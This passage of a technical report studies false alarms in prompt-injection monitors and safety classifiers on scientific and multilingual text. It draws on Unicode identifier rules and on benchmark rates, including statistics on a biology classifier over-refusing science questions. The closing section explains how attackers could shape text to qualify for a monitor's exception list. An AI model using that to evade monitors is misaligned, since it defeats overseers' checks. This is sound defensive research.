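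Browsers' lists of look-alikes also depend on how characters appear on a screen. Firefox treats seven Thai characters as look-alikes on every system and another seven only on desktop Linux, presumably because of the fonts there, but fonts make no difference to a language model.

A browser that wrongly shows a name in Punycode also does less damage than a monitor that withholds a whole email because of one odd word. The address becomes hard to read, but the site stays available. Even so, Mozilla's engineers told wanggang1107 that Punycode names all tend to look alike and mean nothing to people who could have read the original, which makes legitimate names in other scripts easier to imitate.

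Before adopting a rule, a monitor's developers could test it on a large collection of real examples, as Google does. They would need separate collections for different kinds of text, such as chemistry papers, Hebrew news and Russian business email. The count for the Tifinagh rule covered only .com names, so it did not measure the rule's effect on Berber speakers' subdomains or on names under other endings.

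## How do programming tools let scientific and multilingual code through?

A variable name is an identifier, like a domain name, but no registry screens it. Programmers often have good reasons to mix alphabets in variable names, especially if they are scientists or do not work in English. But a single swapped letter can change what a program does. *Unicode Source Code Handling* (Leroy and Davis, 2024) shows a short C program that appears to fill a whole table of numbers with zeros. One of its two counters is a Latin i and the other a Cyrillic і, so the program sets only the diagonal to zero.

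Their document, Unicode Technical Standard 55, is the closest published answer to how to accept honest mixtures of scripts and catch deceptive ones. It tells toolmakers not to apply the plain mixed-script test to program names, because technical terms often come from a different script than the rest of the program. For example, a Russian web server may use the name HTTPЗапрос, "HTTP request", which the plain test would flag just like the disguised "paypal".

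### Splitting a name into chunks

Leroy and Davis split each name into *chunks* at places where a reader can see a new word begin, and then test each chunk separately. Programmers cannot put spaces in names, so they usually mark word boundaries with capitals or punctuation. Three rules find these boundaries:

- A chunk ends after a small letter if a capital follows, so microB becomes micro and B.
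- A chunk begins before a capital if a small letter follows. OCaml becomes O and Caml, and HTTPЗапрос becomes HTTP and Запрос.
- Joining punctuation, such as an underscore, separates the chunks on either side. So does a hyphen in languages that allow one in names. The Catalan raised dot does not, because it belongs inside words.

After the split, HTTP is entirely Latin and Запрос entirely Cyrillic, so both pass. Without the split, the name would fail even the more lenient test that the standard applies to chunks. *Mixed-script detection in identifier chunks* (Leroy, 2022) points out that H, T and P all have Cyrillic look-alikes, so a reader could take the whole name for the Cyrillic НТТРЗапрос, or "NTTR request".

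The idea of testing chunks came from Catherine "whitequark", whose package for the programming language OCaml flags every chunk that mixes scripts. Leroy adopted this approach but allowed mixtures that are too obvious to deceive a reader.

### Confusing chunks and visibly mixed ones

Under the relaxed test, a chunk is *confusing* if it meets both of these conditions:

1. It mixes scripts or characters more freely than Unicode's Highly Restrictive level permits.
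2. It has a twin, meaning a string that looks the same but belongs wholly to one of the chunk's own scripts. Every character in the twin must be on Unicode's list of characters permitted in identifiers.

A chunk that meets only the first condition is *visibly mixed-script*, and it passes. The next table works through the published examples.

| Chunk | Scripts | Twin in a single script | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
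| Строкa | Cyrillic, with a Latin a at the end | Строка, all Cyrillic | Flagged |
| ΜΙΚΡA | Greek, with a Latin A at the end | One all Greek, one all Latin | Flagged |
| Δt | Greek and Latin | None | Passes |
| δt | Greek and Latin | ẟt, all Latin, but ẟ is not on the permitted list | Passes |
| dρ | Latin and Greek | dp, all Latin | Flagged |
| μэow | Greek, Cyrillic and Latin | None | Passes |
| HTTPसर्वर | Latin and Devanagari | None | Passes |

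Δt, a common name for an interval of time, passes because no Latin letter looks like Δ and no Greek letter looks like t. The test can work even where the splitting fails, as in the last row. Devanagari, the script of Hindi, has no capitals, so the rules find no boundary in HTTPसर्वर ("HTTP server"), but the name still passes because nobody could mistake it for a word in one script.

Other scripts without capitals do less well. Lisu, a script from south-western China, has many letters shaped like Latin capitals, so a Lisu word attached directly to "HTML" would be confusing. Leroy suggests putting an underscore between the two, which would also make the name easier to read. He adds that if programmers found this too much work for some pair of scripts, a tool could turn off the check for that pair.

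The test also separates the disguised "paypal" from Toys-Я-Us, which Unicode's restriction levels could not do. It flags "paypal" because the word is a single chunk with an all-Latin look-alike, but it passes Toys-Я-Us because the hyphens split the name into three chunks that each use one script. NF-κB, TNF-α and USB-кабель pass for the same reason. The unit μg is a single chunk, but it passes because its Greek mu has no Latin look-alike.

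### Why the check may need switching off for science

Leroy says the test solves the problem of mathematical notation that mixes scripts "to a limited extent." The names δt and dρ, which both mix Greek and Latin letters, illustrate the limitation.

The Greek letter δ looks exactly like ẟ, a Latin letter delta. Tools that follow the Unicode standard accept the name δt only because Unicode classes ẟ as a technical character and keeps it off the permitted list, so ẟt does not count as a look-alike. If the Unicode Consortium permitted ẟ for some unrelated reason, these tools would start flagging δt.

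The name dρ, for a small change in density, does not pass, however, because Unicode's table lists ρ as a look-alike of p, and "dp" is an acceptable Latin string. Leroy considers this a limitation of the confusables data, since most readers can tell ρ from p. A stricter list of look-alikes could let dρ through, but it could not separate δ from ẟ, which look identical in a good font.

Other scientific expressions have the same problem. The test flags hν, the energy of a photon, as a possible "hv" because the table maps the Greek ν to v. Biologists write the name of one protein as either TNF-α or TNFα. The test accepts the first spelling but flags the second, because TNFα splits into TN and Fα, and Fα looks like "Fa".

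Leroy and Davis acknowledge that some of their checks "may need to be turned off in specialized applications, such as scientific computing." A physicist can turn them off for her own project because she knows what the names mean. An input monitor would have to identify physics text on its own before relaxing any checks, and whether a hostile writer could exploit that is a separate question.

Leroy designed the test mainly for accidents. Someone who works in two alphabets may correct the end of a Russian word while the keyboard is still set to Latin, and produce Строкa, whose last letter is a Latin "a". The program then fails to compile, and the programmer can't see why because the Latin and Cyrillic letters look the same. Leroy considers comparing all the names in a program with one another more effective against deliberate imitation, because a deceptive name needs another name to imitate.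 This comparison can catch a name written entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes, which the chunk test cannot.

Leroy and Davis's condition about twins requires every script code in the twin's resolved script set to appear among the scripts of the original chunk's characters. Since Unicode 18.0, the set for Latin text has included the Hokkien code Hntl, which is not a script of any Latin letter. Taken literally, the condition now rejects every all-Latin twin, including "dp" for dρ. A tool should leave such added codes out of the comparison.

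### An exception for 43 mathematical characters

The chunk test deals with mixtures of letters, but scientists also want symbols in their names, such as the exponent in x². Most programming languages follow Unicode's default definition of an identifier, which permits Greek letters and even styled ones like 𝑓 but not ² or ∇. The optional *mathematical compatibility notation profile* adds 43 characters: the signs ∂ and ∇ with their bold and italic versions, the infinity sign, and the superscript and subscript forms of the ten digits, the parentheses and the signs +, − and =.

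Leroy (2022), in *Mathematical notation profile for default identifiers*, considered candidate characters one at a time. A character had a stronger case if programmers already used it in names, or if the plain substitutes for it were missing or ambiguous. It had a weaker case if a programming language used it, or might use it, as an operator such as +, or if programmers were likely to type a look-alike in its place.

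| Character | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| ² and ₂ | Admitted | The plain name x2 can mean x² or x₂, sometimes within one project |
| ∂ | Admitted | It also marks the boundary of a set, which a plain d does not convey |
| ∞ | Admitted | "Inf" can also mean infimum, a different mathematical term |
| ∆, the increment sign | Excluded | Programmers mostly type the Greek Δ instead |
| ∑, the summation sign | Excluded | It can be an operator, and programmers mostly type the Greek Σ |
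| √ | Excluded | The language Julia already uses it as an operator |
| ∅, the empty set | Excluded | Programmers also use the Scandinavian letter Ø |
| ☉, the Sun | Excluded | It resembles the operator ⊙, and nobody was using it in names |

The second criterion against allowing a character concerns accidental mistakes. If a language accepted both ∆x and Δx as separate names, a scientist could type the wrong one and get an error or a wrong result with no visible cause. Leroy left deliberate imitation to other checks.

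*Unicode Identifiers and Syntax* (Davis and Leroy, 2025) recommends listing the characters individually for this kind of exception. The Unicode category that includes all the superscript and subscript digits also includes characters such as ⑴ and ⒈, which hardly belong in names. Whole blocks of code points also include unwanted characters, and can leave out wanted ones. The same advice suits a monitor's exceptions for mathematics, since the italic ℎ is outside the main block of styled letters.

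The profile came about because a stricter rule had broken people's programs. From 2011, C++ accepted nearly any Unicode character in names. C++23 then adopted the default definition and applied it to older versions too, which made x² and x₂ invalid. According to a request filed with the developers of the Rust language, the C++ compiler Clang stopped accepting names like x₁ in version 14 and accepted them again in version 16. The developer who restored them explained in LLVM's *Implement the proposed UAX Profile* that scientists commonly use these symbols. *Adjust identifier following new Unicode recommendations* (Leroy, 2025), which asks the C++ committee to adopt the profile officially, reports that Clang has had it since 2022 and that user complaints have stopped.

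The years when almost no characters were forbidden also gave the Consortium a large body of real text written without the filter, which filter designers rarely have. It searched public C++, Swift and Julia programs and found that people had used only a few characters that the default definition lacked. Some had also used emoji, but mostly as placeholder names in test code, so the standard does not recommend emoji for programming languages.

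In January 2026 Scherer and Hadley recommended guaranteeing that later versions of Unicode may add characters to the list but never remove any. They cited more than three years of use in Clang and noted that the C++ committee was considering the profile for C++29.

The Consortium left the 43 characters out of the default definition because user names and other identifiers also rely on it. If it had added them, a social media user name followed by a superscript footnote number would have become a different person's user name. The characters also remain off the permitted list, so a compiler can accept x² and still warn about it.

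In *C++ Identifier Security using Unicode Standard Annex 39*, Urban (2022) argued that the C++ language itself should enforce Unicode's security rules, because reviewers cannot see look-alikes without special tools. Leroy answers that a language needs stable rules about valid names, while defences against imitation have to change as the data improves. Changing the language may stop a working program from compiling, whereas changing a warning only gives the programmer a new message.

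### Rust's warnings

Rust has accepted names in most of the world's scripts since 2021. Its compiler has four warnings for such names, all defined in *non_ascii_idents.rs*. The one that flags every name containing a non-ASCII character is off by default, and the other three are on.

One Rust warning covers characters outside Unicode's permitted list. Rust's example is a constant called µ, written with the micro sign. A physicist can avoid this warning by typing the Greek μ instead.

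The next check compares names by their skeletons and reports any two in the same *crate* (a unit of Rust code) that look alike, such as Ě and Ĕ. It ignores pairs of plain ASCII names. Programmers are already used to l and 1 looking alike, and a warning about every such pair would mostly annoy people who never use another alphabet.

The last default warning concerns scripts, but it allows names that mix them. The *Non-Ascii idents stabilization report* explains that programmers will want names like 家_opt, which joins the Chinese character for "home" to an English abbreviation. Rust warns about a script only if every letter the whole crate uses from it has a look-alike in another script. It treats a letter without a look-alike as evidence that the programmer is using that script on purpose. Latin is exempt because otherwise programs with a few short names could trigger the warning.

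Rust would therefore warn about a crate whose only Greek letter was ρ, but not about one that also used λ. This rule suits scientific code better than the chunk test does, because scientific code tends to use several Greek letters. Rust still compares names after accepting Greek, so it would report dρ if the same crate contained dp.

Rust's warning lists the script and code points detected and includes a note to "recheck" that they are intended. The program still compiles unless the project treats warnings as errors.

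Rust's warnings can miss some look-alike names. After researchers publicised look-alike attacks on source code in 2021, a maintainer replied on the feature's tracking issue that Rust was unaffected because it already had these warnings, which was a little too confident. Leroy and Davis point out that Rust compares names without first putting right-to-left text in display order, so it can miss some pairs that contain Hebrew or Arabic letters. Rust's *RFC* (2025), a proposal to extend the permitted names, includes two forms of the Chinese character for "phoenix", 鳯 and 鳳, that a program can use as separate names without any warning.

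The same proposal gives examples of legitimate code with names in Greek, Korean and Ukrainian that compiles without warnings, but styled letters such as 𝑥 trigger one. These are individual examples, so they do not give a false-positive rate.

The proposal would add the mathematical characters to Rust. One reviewer was reluctant to depart from Unicode's recommendations. Another replied that the profile was itself a Unicode recommendation that each language could choose to adopt. The first draft included the bold and italic versions of ∂ and ∇, with a warning, but a later draft submitted to Rust leaves them out.

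Rust was stricter about invisible characters. When the feature became official, its developers decided to reject the zero-width joiner and non-joiner in names while they waited for feedback. Leroy and Davis would accept both characters wherever spelling needs them, as in the Persian به‌روز ("update"). They would still warn about a non-joiner between the V and e of "Version", where its only effect is to make two identical-looking names different.

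### Visual Studio Code's highlighting

Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, judged characters one at a time when it first introduced highlighting for suspicious Unicode characters (Visual Studio Code, *November 2021 (version 1.63)*, 2021). Two months later, the editor began to avoid highlighting characters in supported languages (Visual Studio Code, *January 2022 (version 1.64)*, 2022). The following month, to reduce false positives, it also stopped highlighting ambiguous and invisible characters if their neighbours visibly belong to a non-ASCII script (Visual Studio Code, 2022).

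Microsoft revised the feature twice within about three months, both times to highlight less. Leroy and Davis describe highlighting every character that resembles an ASCII one as "ill-advised", because the false-positive rate is unacceptable for people who write in other scripts. Those people would turn the highlighting off, even though it could help them most, since they are the most likely to mistype a letter by using the wrong keyboard layout.

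The rule about neighbours exempts a Cyrillic а in a Russian word from highlighting, but not a rare letter among Latin ones. In 2025 Leroy observed that the editor still highlighted the ʻokina, the letter in Hawaiʻi that looks like an opening quotation mark. The ʻokina is on Unicode's permitted list and is correct Hawaiian spelling, but every letter around it is ASCII. The α in TNF-α is in much the same position when it appears in an English sentence.

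A monitor could combine the editor's rule with Rust's by checking whether a letter's neighbours share its script and whether the document genuinely uses that script elsewhere. The second check works for Rust because most programmers want the compiler to catch their mistakes. It is weaker for email, where a stranger may have written the whole message and could add genuine text in the same script to pass the check.

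### Comments and quoted text

Programs also contain prose, in comments for human readers and in *strings*, the text that a program displays or processes. The standard checks these much less than it checks names. For comments, Leroy and Davis recommend a warning if the text contains a look-alike of the symbol that ends the comment, since a reader might mistake the rest of the comment for working code. They advise against the equivalent check for strings because it would raise too many false alarms. Ordinary strings often contain curly quotation marks, which resemble the straight ones that end a string.

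They also tell language designers never to silently normalise the contents of strings, although they recommend normalising names. For names in case-sensitive languages, they prefer NFC to NFKC. Python uses NFKC, which makes the bold italic 𝒓 and the plain r the same variable. In one of their examples, a physicist's function appears to multiply by a position vector 𝒓 but multiplies by its length, because a line that sets r has overwritten 𝒓.

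The chunk test does not apply to comments or strings. A programming agent reads them along with the code, and a comment is a natural place to put a sentence addressed to the agent. The standard gives a monitor no more guidance on comments and strings than it does on an email.

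## How often do AI filters wrongly flag specialist and multilingual text?

Most monitors that check prose use trained classifiers instead of published character rules. Nobody can tell from a classifier's code which harmless texts it will flag, so researchers run it on such texts and count the flags. Published rates range from zero to nearly 100% and depend at least as much on the choice of harmless text as on the filter.

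### Harmless prompts that resemble attacks

The best-known test of this kind is NotInject, from *InjecGuard* (2024). The paper identified words that are much more frequent in known injection attacks than in ordinary user messages, removed irrelevant ones, and used a language model to write harmless sentences around the rest. Because the sentences are harmless, every flag is a false positive. NotInject has 339 sentences, with 113 each containing one, two or three of these trigger words.

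In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), IBM's guard model Granite wrongly flagged two of the sentences with one trigger word and 12 of those with three. Qwen3Guard flagged none and four, respectively, and WildGuard flagged one and three. The paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none of the 339 sentences. But zero errors in *n* trials rules out only error rates above about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, so LLaDA-Guard's true rate on such sentences could still be as high as 0.9%.

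A successor, *CAPTURE* (2025), places trigger words in realistic contexts from six subject areas, but it has only 171 harmless examples for validation and testing. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) has 1,472 harmless English prompts. Of these, 600 were written for the test, and the other 872 were chosen from public collections of chatbot prompts because they mention subjects such as security, system prompts or instructions.

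The best detector that Shire and Kim trained flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts but 38% of this set. Four publicly available models flagged between 15% and 80% of the set. A simple list of keywords and patterns caught only 3.5% of real attacks but flagged 23% of the harmless prompts. Researchers have therefore measured false alarms well for at least one group of specialists, people who write about AI security.

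Adjusting the threshold did not solve the problem, because the detector gave many harmless prompts very high scores. In one training run, 32% of the harmless prompts scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for injection, and few scored near the middle. Training on more harmless prompts that resembled attacks removed nearly all false alarms on the specially written prompts, but many remained on prompts from public collections. A developer who adds a few invented formulas to a monitor's training data may likewise see little improvement on real papers.

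Shire and Kim chose difficult prompts on purpose and warn against reading their results as rates for everyday use.

### The same detector on different harmless text

Three studies tested the same two detectors, so their results show how much the false-positive rate depends on the text. One is ProtectAI v2, an English detector with more than five million downloads, and the other is Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta.

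| Harmless text | Number of texts | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project descriptions, business emails and web pages | 7,504 | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| Tool outputs from AgentDojo, a set of office, travel and banking tasks | 339 | 30.1% | 0.6% |
| Tool outputs from τ-bench, a set of customer service tasks | 1,533 | 66.9% | 0.0% |
| Prompts that resemble attacks | 1,472 | 21.6% | 15.2% |
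| Queries in 133 languages | 33,957 | About 40% | About 2% |

The first three rows come from Liu, the fourth from Shire and Kim, and the last from figures in Ant Group's paper *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026).

ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of the web pages in the first row, so a developer who tested it on web pages would expect few problems. But in AgentDojo, its false alarms would have stopped 69% of tasks. Tool outputs are mostly records, lists and short confirmations, which look unlike the prompts in most training data. Shire and Kim saw a similar effect when they reformatted harmless prompts, for instance by wrapping them in JSON. Their three detectors flagged 78% to 81% of the reformatted prompts, though the prompts were already difficult before reformatting.

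Scientific data often reaches an agent in such formats. A table of laboratory measurements could set off a detector because of its layout, even if it contained no unusual characters.

Prompt Guard 2 has low false-alarm rates on most of these texts, but it caught only 37% of the attacks in PIDS-Bench and 12% of the risky queries in Ant Group's test, which covers many risks that Meta did not design it to detect. Horizon-Labs, which its makers trained on the kind of text agents read, did well on both counts. It wrongly flagged none of the AgentDojo outputs and 0.7% of those from τ-bench. With its threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, it caught 82% of the injections in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench.

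### Languages other than English

Ant Group's paper reports each guard's precision (the share of its flags that are correct) and recall (the share of risky queries it catches). Together with the numbers of risky and harmless queries, these give the false-positive rate:

false-positive rate = recall × (risky queries ÷ harmless queries) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

For ProtectAI v2, this rate is 0.526 × (29,474 ÷ 33,957) × 0.4675 ÷ 0.5325, or about 40%. The same calculation gives the other rates below.

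| Guard | Languages it supports | Harmless queries flagged | Risky queries caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | English | 40% | 53% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 | English | 17% | 79% |
| Nemotron Guard v3 | 9 | 14% | 69% |
| SingGuard-NSFA 9B, the paper's own model | 133 | 4% | 99% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 | 2% | 53% |
| WildGuard | English | 1% | 52% |
| Qwen3Guard | 119 | 0.5% | 48% |

One English-only guard has the highest rate of wrong flags and another has one of the lowest, so a guard will not necessarily flag text in a language it does not support. WildGuard seems to let most unfamiliar text through, harmless or not.

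These rates combine all 133 languages, which have very unequal shares. Each English query has a Chinese translation and a translation into one other language. Half of those other translations are spread over 120 less widely used languages, with roughly 47 harmless queries in each. If a guard flagged every harmless query in one of these languages, its overall rate would rise by only 0.14 percentage points.

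*Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for running language models, compares the makers' own guards with four public ones in six languages. One of their guards detected harmful prompts about as well as a version of Qwen3Guard, with less than half as many false alarms. It flagged 9.8% of harmless items, while two small versions of Qwen3Guard and another model, gpt-oss-safeguard, flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%. Those rates are far above the 0.5% for the larger Qwen3Guard in Ant Group's test. Model size may explain some of the difference, but the choice of harmless items probably matters too.

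Much of the multilingual research concerns harmful requests that guards miss. *SEALGuard* (2025) tested existing guards on 80,601 prompts, all unsafe, in English and nine Southeast Asian languages, so the test could not produce false positives. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) cites several other large benchmarks as evidence that guards often perform worse outside English. *BabelSafe* (2026) does report false-positive rates for 11 multilingual guards.

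*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) warns that good results in English do not show that a guard works in other languages. The paper also uses PolyGuardPrompts, a set of about 29,000 pairs of prompts and answers in 17 languages. That set is translated from English, as is the non-English part of Ant Group's set. Translated prompts may contain fewer mixed-script words, such as the Russian USB-кабель, than prompts people write in their own language.

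*Sentra-Guard* (2025) reports false-positive rates below 2.1% for every combination of language and model it tried, with the highest rate, 2.0%, in Arabic. The system translates prompts before checking them, which may help. But the counts for its main test are inconsistent. 24,144 correct results out of 24,145 would mean only one error, yet the paper also reports one missed attack and seven false alarms.

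Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, tested a scanner for shopping agents on 50 harmless texts, including product descriptions, shop policies, developer documentation and prose in Spanish, French, German and Hebrew. The scanner wrongly blocked six (12%). They list the figure "2/6" beside a rule for Hebrew command words that fired on ordinary policy text.

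That figure probably means that Hebrew accounted for two of the six false alarms, not that the scanner flagged two of six Hebrew texts, because two other causes are also marked "2/6" and the three counts add up to six. The breakdown does not list how many of the 50 texts were in Hebrew, so the false alarm rate for Hebrew cannot be calculated from it. Even if the scanner had flagged two of six Hebrew texts, the true rate could lie anywhere between about 10% and 70%. The 12% rate for the whole test is also uncertain, with a range of 6% to 24%. The false alarms do show that a rule about word meaning can misfire on a language without any look-alike characters.

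### Blocked science questions

Some safety classifiers look for dangerous subjects instead of injected instructions. The most detailed figures on science come from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 with a classifier for biology. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. It expected many false positives but considered them acceptable because misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

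In July, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues measured the effect on standard medical tests (*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, 2026).

| Test | Subject | Questions | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical licensing exams | 1,273 | 222 (17.4%) |
| PubMedQA | Abstracts of research papers | 1,000 | 200 (20.0%) |
| MedXpertQA | Specialist medical exams | 2,450 | 305 (12.4%) |
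| RareBench | Diagnosis of rare diseases | 1,122 | 1,115 (99.4%) |

Two earlier Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of the questions in any of these tests. Of the MedQA questions that Fable 5 refused, 92% came from the basic science part of the exam, compared with 45% of those it answered.

These rates describe the classifier at launch. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. In the company's testing, the retrained classifier diverted about 85% fewer biology queries to a less capable model. It still diverts requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design. Some of these false positives are deliberate, because Anthropic keeps a safety margin in which the classifier blocks requests that are very likely harmless.

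The anonymous *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* tested Fable 5 on 15 multiple-choice questions from each of eight subjects and found that it blocked 43 of the 120, or 36%. It blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, 11 on virology and none on high-school mathematics. With only 15 questions, the true block rate for mathematics could be as high as about 20%. The questions were also mostly in plain text, so they are little evidence of how often Fable 5 blocks dense notation.

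AI laboratories say that newer models refuse fewer harmless requests, but *RefusalBench* (2026) reports that for science these claims "currently rest on no shared evidence base". *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) found significant refusal rates for routine biology tasks. It attributes them to surface wording, which may lead a model to refuse a harmless task because of a keyword yet overlook a hazard in a protein structure file. An input monitor that relied on suspicious words or characters could make the same two mistakes.

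### PromptShield's rule and a gene name

Some open tools use a fixed rule for mixed scripts. PromptShield, which scans prompts and configuration files, checks each word separately and reports it as "CRITICAL" if it mixes Latin letters with Cyrillic or Greek ones. According to its documentation, the rule ignores individual look-alike characters to avoid false positives in multilingual text, but the documentation gives no false-positive rate.

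This works for a page with a Russian paragraph followed by an English one, but not for the gene name TNFα, which has three Latin letters and a Greek one. The documentation recommends replacing the odd character with one from the intended script, but the Greek letter is intentional. The documentation does not specify whether a hyphen ends a word, so the result for TNF-α is unclear.

Applied as written, PromptShield's rule is stricter than the chunk test in Unicode's standard for source code. The Unicode test flags text that mixes scripts only if it could pass for a word in a single script.

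| Text | PromptShield's rule | Unicode's chunk test |
|---|---|---|
| "paypal" with a Cyrillic а | Critical | Flagged |
| TNFα | Critical | Flagged |
| μg, with the Greek letter mu | Critical | Passes |
| Δt | Critical | Passes |
| HTTPЗапрос | Critical | Passes |
| Tシャツ | Passes | Passes |

An agent that searches medical literature will often meet words with Greek letters, such as "β-blocker" and "μg". *Invisible to humans, visible to machines* (2026) checked four services, including PubMed, that supply records of research papers to other software. The services preserved Greek letters in 95% to 99% of cases, so these letters nearly always reach the agent.

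ResumeShield, an open tool for screening job applications, has a similar rule. It reports any word that mixes Latin with another alphabet, as well as invisible formatting characters, including the non-joiner that Persian spelling needs. Barach (2026), in *ResumeShield*, argues that both are abnormal in a resume, whatever the text says. An immunologist's list of publications would be an exception, as would a resume in Persian.

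The tool flagged none of Barach's 32 clean resumes, which were all synthetic. A sample this small can't rule out a false-positive rate as high as about 11%. Barach says the result applies to this collection and is not guaranteed elsewhere.

### Why a 1% error rate produces mostly false alarms

In the earlier example of 10,000 texts, the monitor raised about eleven false alarms for each correct one. The ratio gets much worse when disguised text is rarer. Suppose a monitor reads a million inputs, 100 of which contain disguised instructions. It catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

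- True alarms: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- False alarms: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are correct, or about one in 106. In general, if *p* is the share of inputs that are disguised, *s* the share of those that the monitor catches, and *f* its false-positive rate, then

share of alarms that are correct = *ps* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Catching all 100 disguised inputs would hardly help, because it would add only five true alarms and leave 9,999 false ones. For half of the monitor's alarms to be correct, its false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one harmless text in 10,500. Demonstrating such a low rate would require testing about 32,000 harmless texts without a false alarm, nearly a hundred times as many as NotInject contains.

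Overall accuracy hides the problem. The monitor in this example classifies 99.0% of inputs correctly, but one that never flagged anything would classify 99.99% correctly. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) has a real example of such an imbalance, in data from a contest in which people attacked an email assistant. Fully successful attacks make up 0.81% of the entries in one phase and 0.34% in the other, so a program that always predicted failure would be more than 99% accurate.

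True alarms make up a larger share of all alarms where attacks are more common. Barach cites a study of about 200,000 real resumes, around 1% of which contained hidden instructions. If a monitor caught 94% of those, as ResumeShield did with its synthetic examples, and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would raise about 1,890 true alarms and 1,980 false ones. With a false-positive rate of 11%, which Barach's test cannot rule out, it would raise more than 21,000 false alarms.

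### How an average hides a group

A monitor's overall false-positive rate is the average of its rates for different groups of text, weighted by each group's share of harmless traffic. If specialist text makes up 2% of harmless traffic and the monitor flags 20% of that text, those errors add only 0.4 percentage points (0.02 × 20%) to the overall rate.

A monitor could have a false-positive rate of only 1% overall while wrongly flagging one in five specialist texts. Its rate for all other text would be about 0.6%.

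| | Specialist text | Other text |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmless traffic | 2% | 98% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 0.6% |
| Share of all false alarms | 40% | 60% |
| Chance of at least one false alarm in a task with 20 texts | 99% | 12% |

The last row assumes that errors fall independently within each group.

Shire and Kim tested a detector on 250 harmless texts from each of four fields. It flagged 0.2% of the medical texts, 1% of the financial texts and 2.9% of the computer code, but 25% of the legal texts, which came from the European Court of Human Rights. The average was 7.4%, well above the rate in three of the fields and well below the rate for legal texts. The legal rate varied widely between training runs, but a much simpler detector also flagged 25% of the legal texts and at most 1.2% of the texts in any other field.

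The medical result also shows that specialist vocabulary does not always cause false alarms. A developer cannot guess which groups' text a filter will wrongly flag, and has to measure the false alarm rate for each group.

### The missing test

No published study appears to have measured how often prompt-injection detectors or safety classifiers flag mathematical notation or scientific text that mixes scripts. The closest evidence for mathematics comes from the 15 questions put to Fable 5. Detectors of machine-written text have performed badly on scientific prose, and one labelled 76% of human-written abstracts as machine-written (*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, 2026). Its makers attribute these errors to formal style, not unusual characters.

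The missing test would need real documents, since detectors can behave differently on invented or translated examples. A useful collection would have separate groups for mathematics, chemistry, molecular biology and phonetics, and for everyday writing in languages such as Russian, Hebrew, Persian and Japanese. Each group should include many authors, because papers from one laboratory repeat the same few symbols. Researchers should also present the documents in the forms an agent receives, as web pages, extracted text and database records.

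The researchers could test whether the characters cause the false alarms by running each scientific document through the monitor twice, once as published and once with its symbols spelled out, so that TNF-α becomes "TNF-alpha". If the monitor flags only the published version, the characters are the cause. If it flags both, the cause is more likely to be the subject, style or layout. For Russian or Hebrew, they could compare passages containing Latin abbreviations with similar passages without them.

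About 300 documents without a false alarm would show that a group's false-alarm rate is below 1%, and 3,000 would show that it is below 0.1%. If the rate were near 20%, 1,000 documents would measure it to within about 2.5 percentage points. Testing ten groups with 3,000 documents each would take 30,000 documents, slightly fewer than the number of harmless queries in Ant Group's test.

The researchers would also have to report how much disguised text the monitor catches in each group at the same threshold, because a monitor that never flagged anything would otherwise get a perfect score.

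## Do exception lists become a way around the monitor?

If a monitor flags one chemistry paper in five, a developer may add chemistry papers to an exception list, which names the characters, formats, subjects, sources or users for which the monitor relaxes or skips a check. This removes false alarms immediately, but it also gives attackers a reason to make their text qualify for the exemption.

Whether an exception list becomes a way around the monitor depends on who controls the condition for the exception and how much checking the exception removes. The best-measured public case is a web defence that mostly relies on lists of trusted hosts. About half of even its stricter set-ups gave no real protection.

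### What an exception depends on

| The exception depends on | Who controls that | What goes unchecked if the monitor skips it | Who keeps the exception current |
|---|---|---|---|
| A character, such as μ | The writer | That character, wherever it occurs | The monitor's developer |
| The format, such as a formula or code block | The writer | Everything inside the block | The developer of the program that detects the format |
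| The detected language or subject | The writer, through the choice of words | The whole passage or document | The developer of the language or subject detector |
| The source website | The site's owner, and anyone who can post there | Everything on the site | Whoever maintains the list of sites |
| A verified user | The company that verifies users | The user's requests, or everything the agent reads for that user | The same company |

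How easily an exception can be abused depends on how hard it is to meet its condition dishonestly. The first three conditions are properties of the text, so a hostile writer controls them directly. Control over a website or a verified identity is harder to get.

Some exceptions skip the check entirely. Others switch off only one rule, or replace the check with one that suits the text better.

This difference matters most once attackers adapt. In the earlier example, specialist text made up 2% of harmless traffic and caused 40% of all false alarms, so exempting it would cut the overall false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.6%. The cost depends on how much disguised text also qualifies. If the monitor normally catches a share *s* of disguised texts, a share *a* of them qualifies for the exception, and the monitor still catches a share *t* of those, then overall it catches

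(1 − *a*)*s* + *at*.

The table uses a monitor that normally catches 95% of disguised texts. The narrower check in the last column catches 70%.

| Disguised texts that qualify | Caught if the monitor skips exempt text | Caught if it uses a narrower check |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 93.1% | 94.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 82.5% |
| 100% | 0% | 70% |

A developer who tested the exception on old attacks would get results similar to the first row, because the writers of those attacks had no reason to qualify for the exception, whereas later attackers do. Making the exception's condition hard to fake keeps the monitor's results close to the first row, and continuing to check text that qualifies improves the results in the bottom row.

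### Characters, and where they may appear

For identifiers, the Unicode Consortium expresses exceptions as a formula:

C′ = (C ∩ Allowed) ∪ Exception

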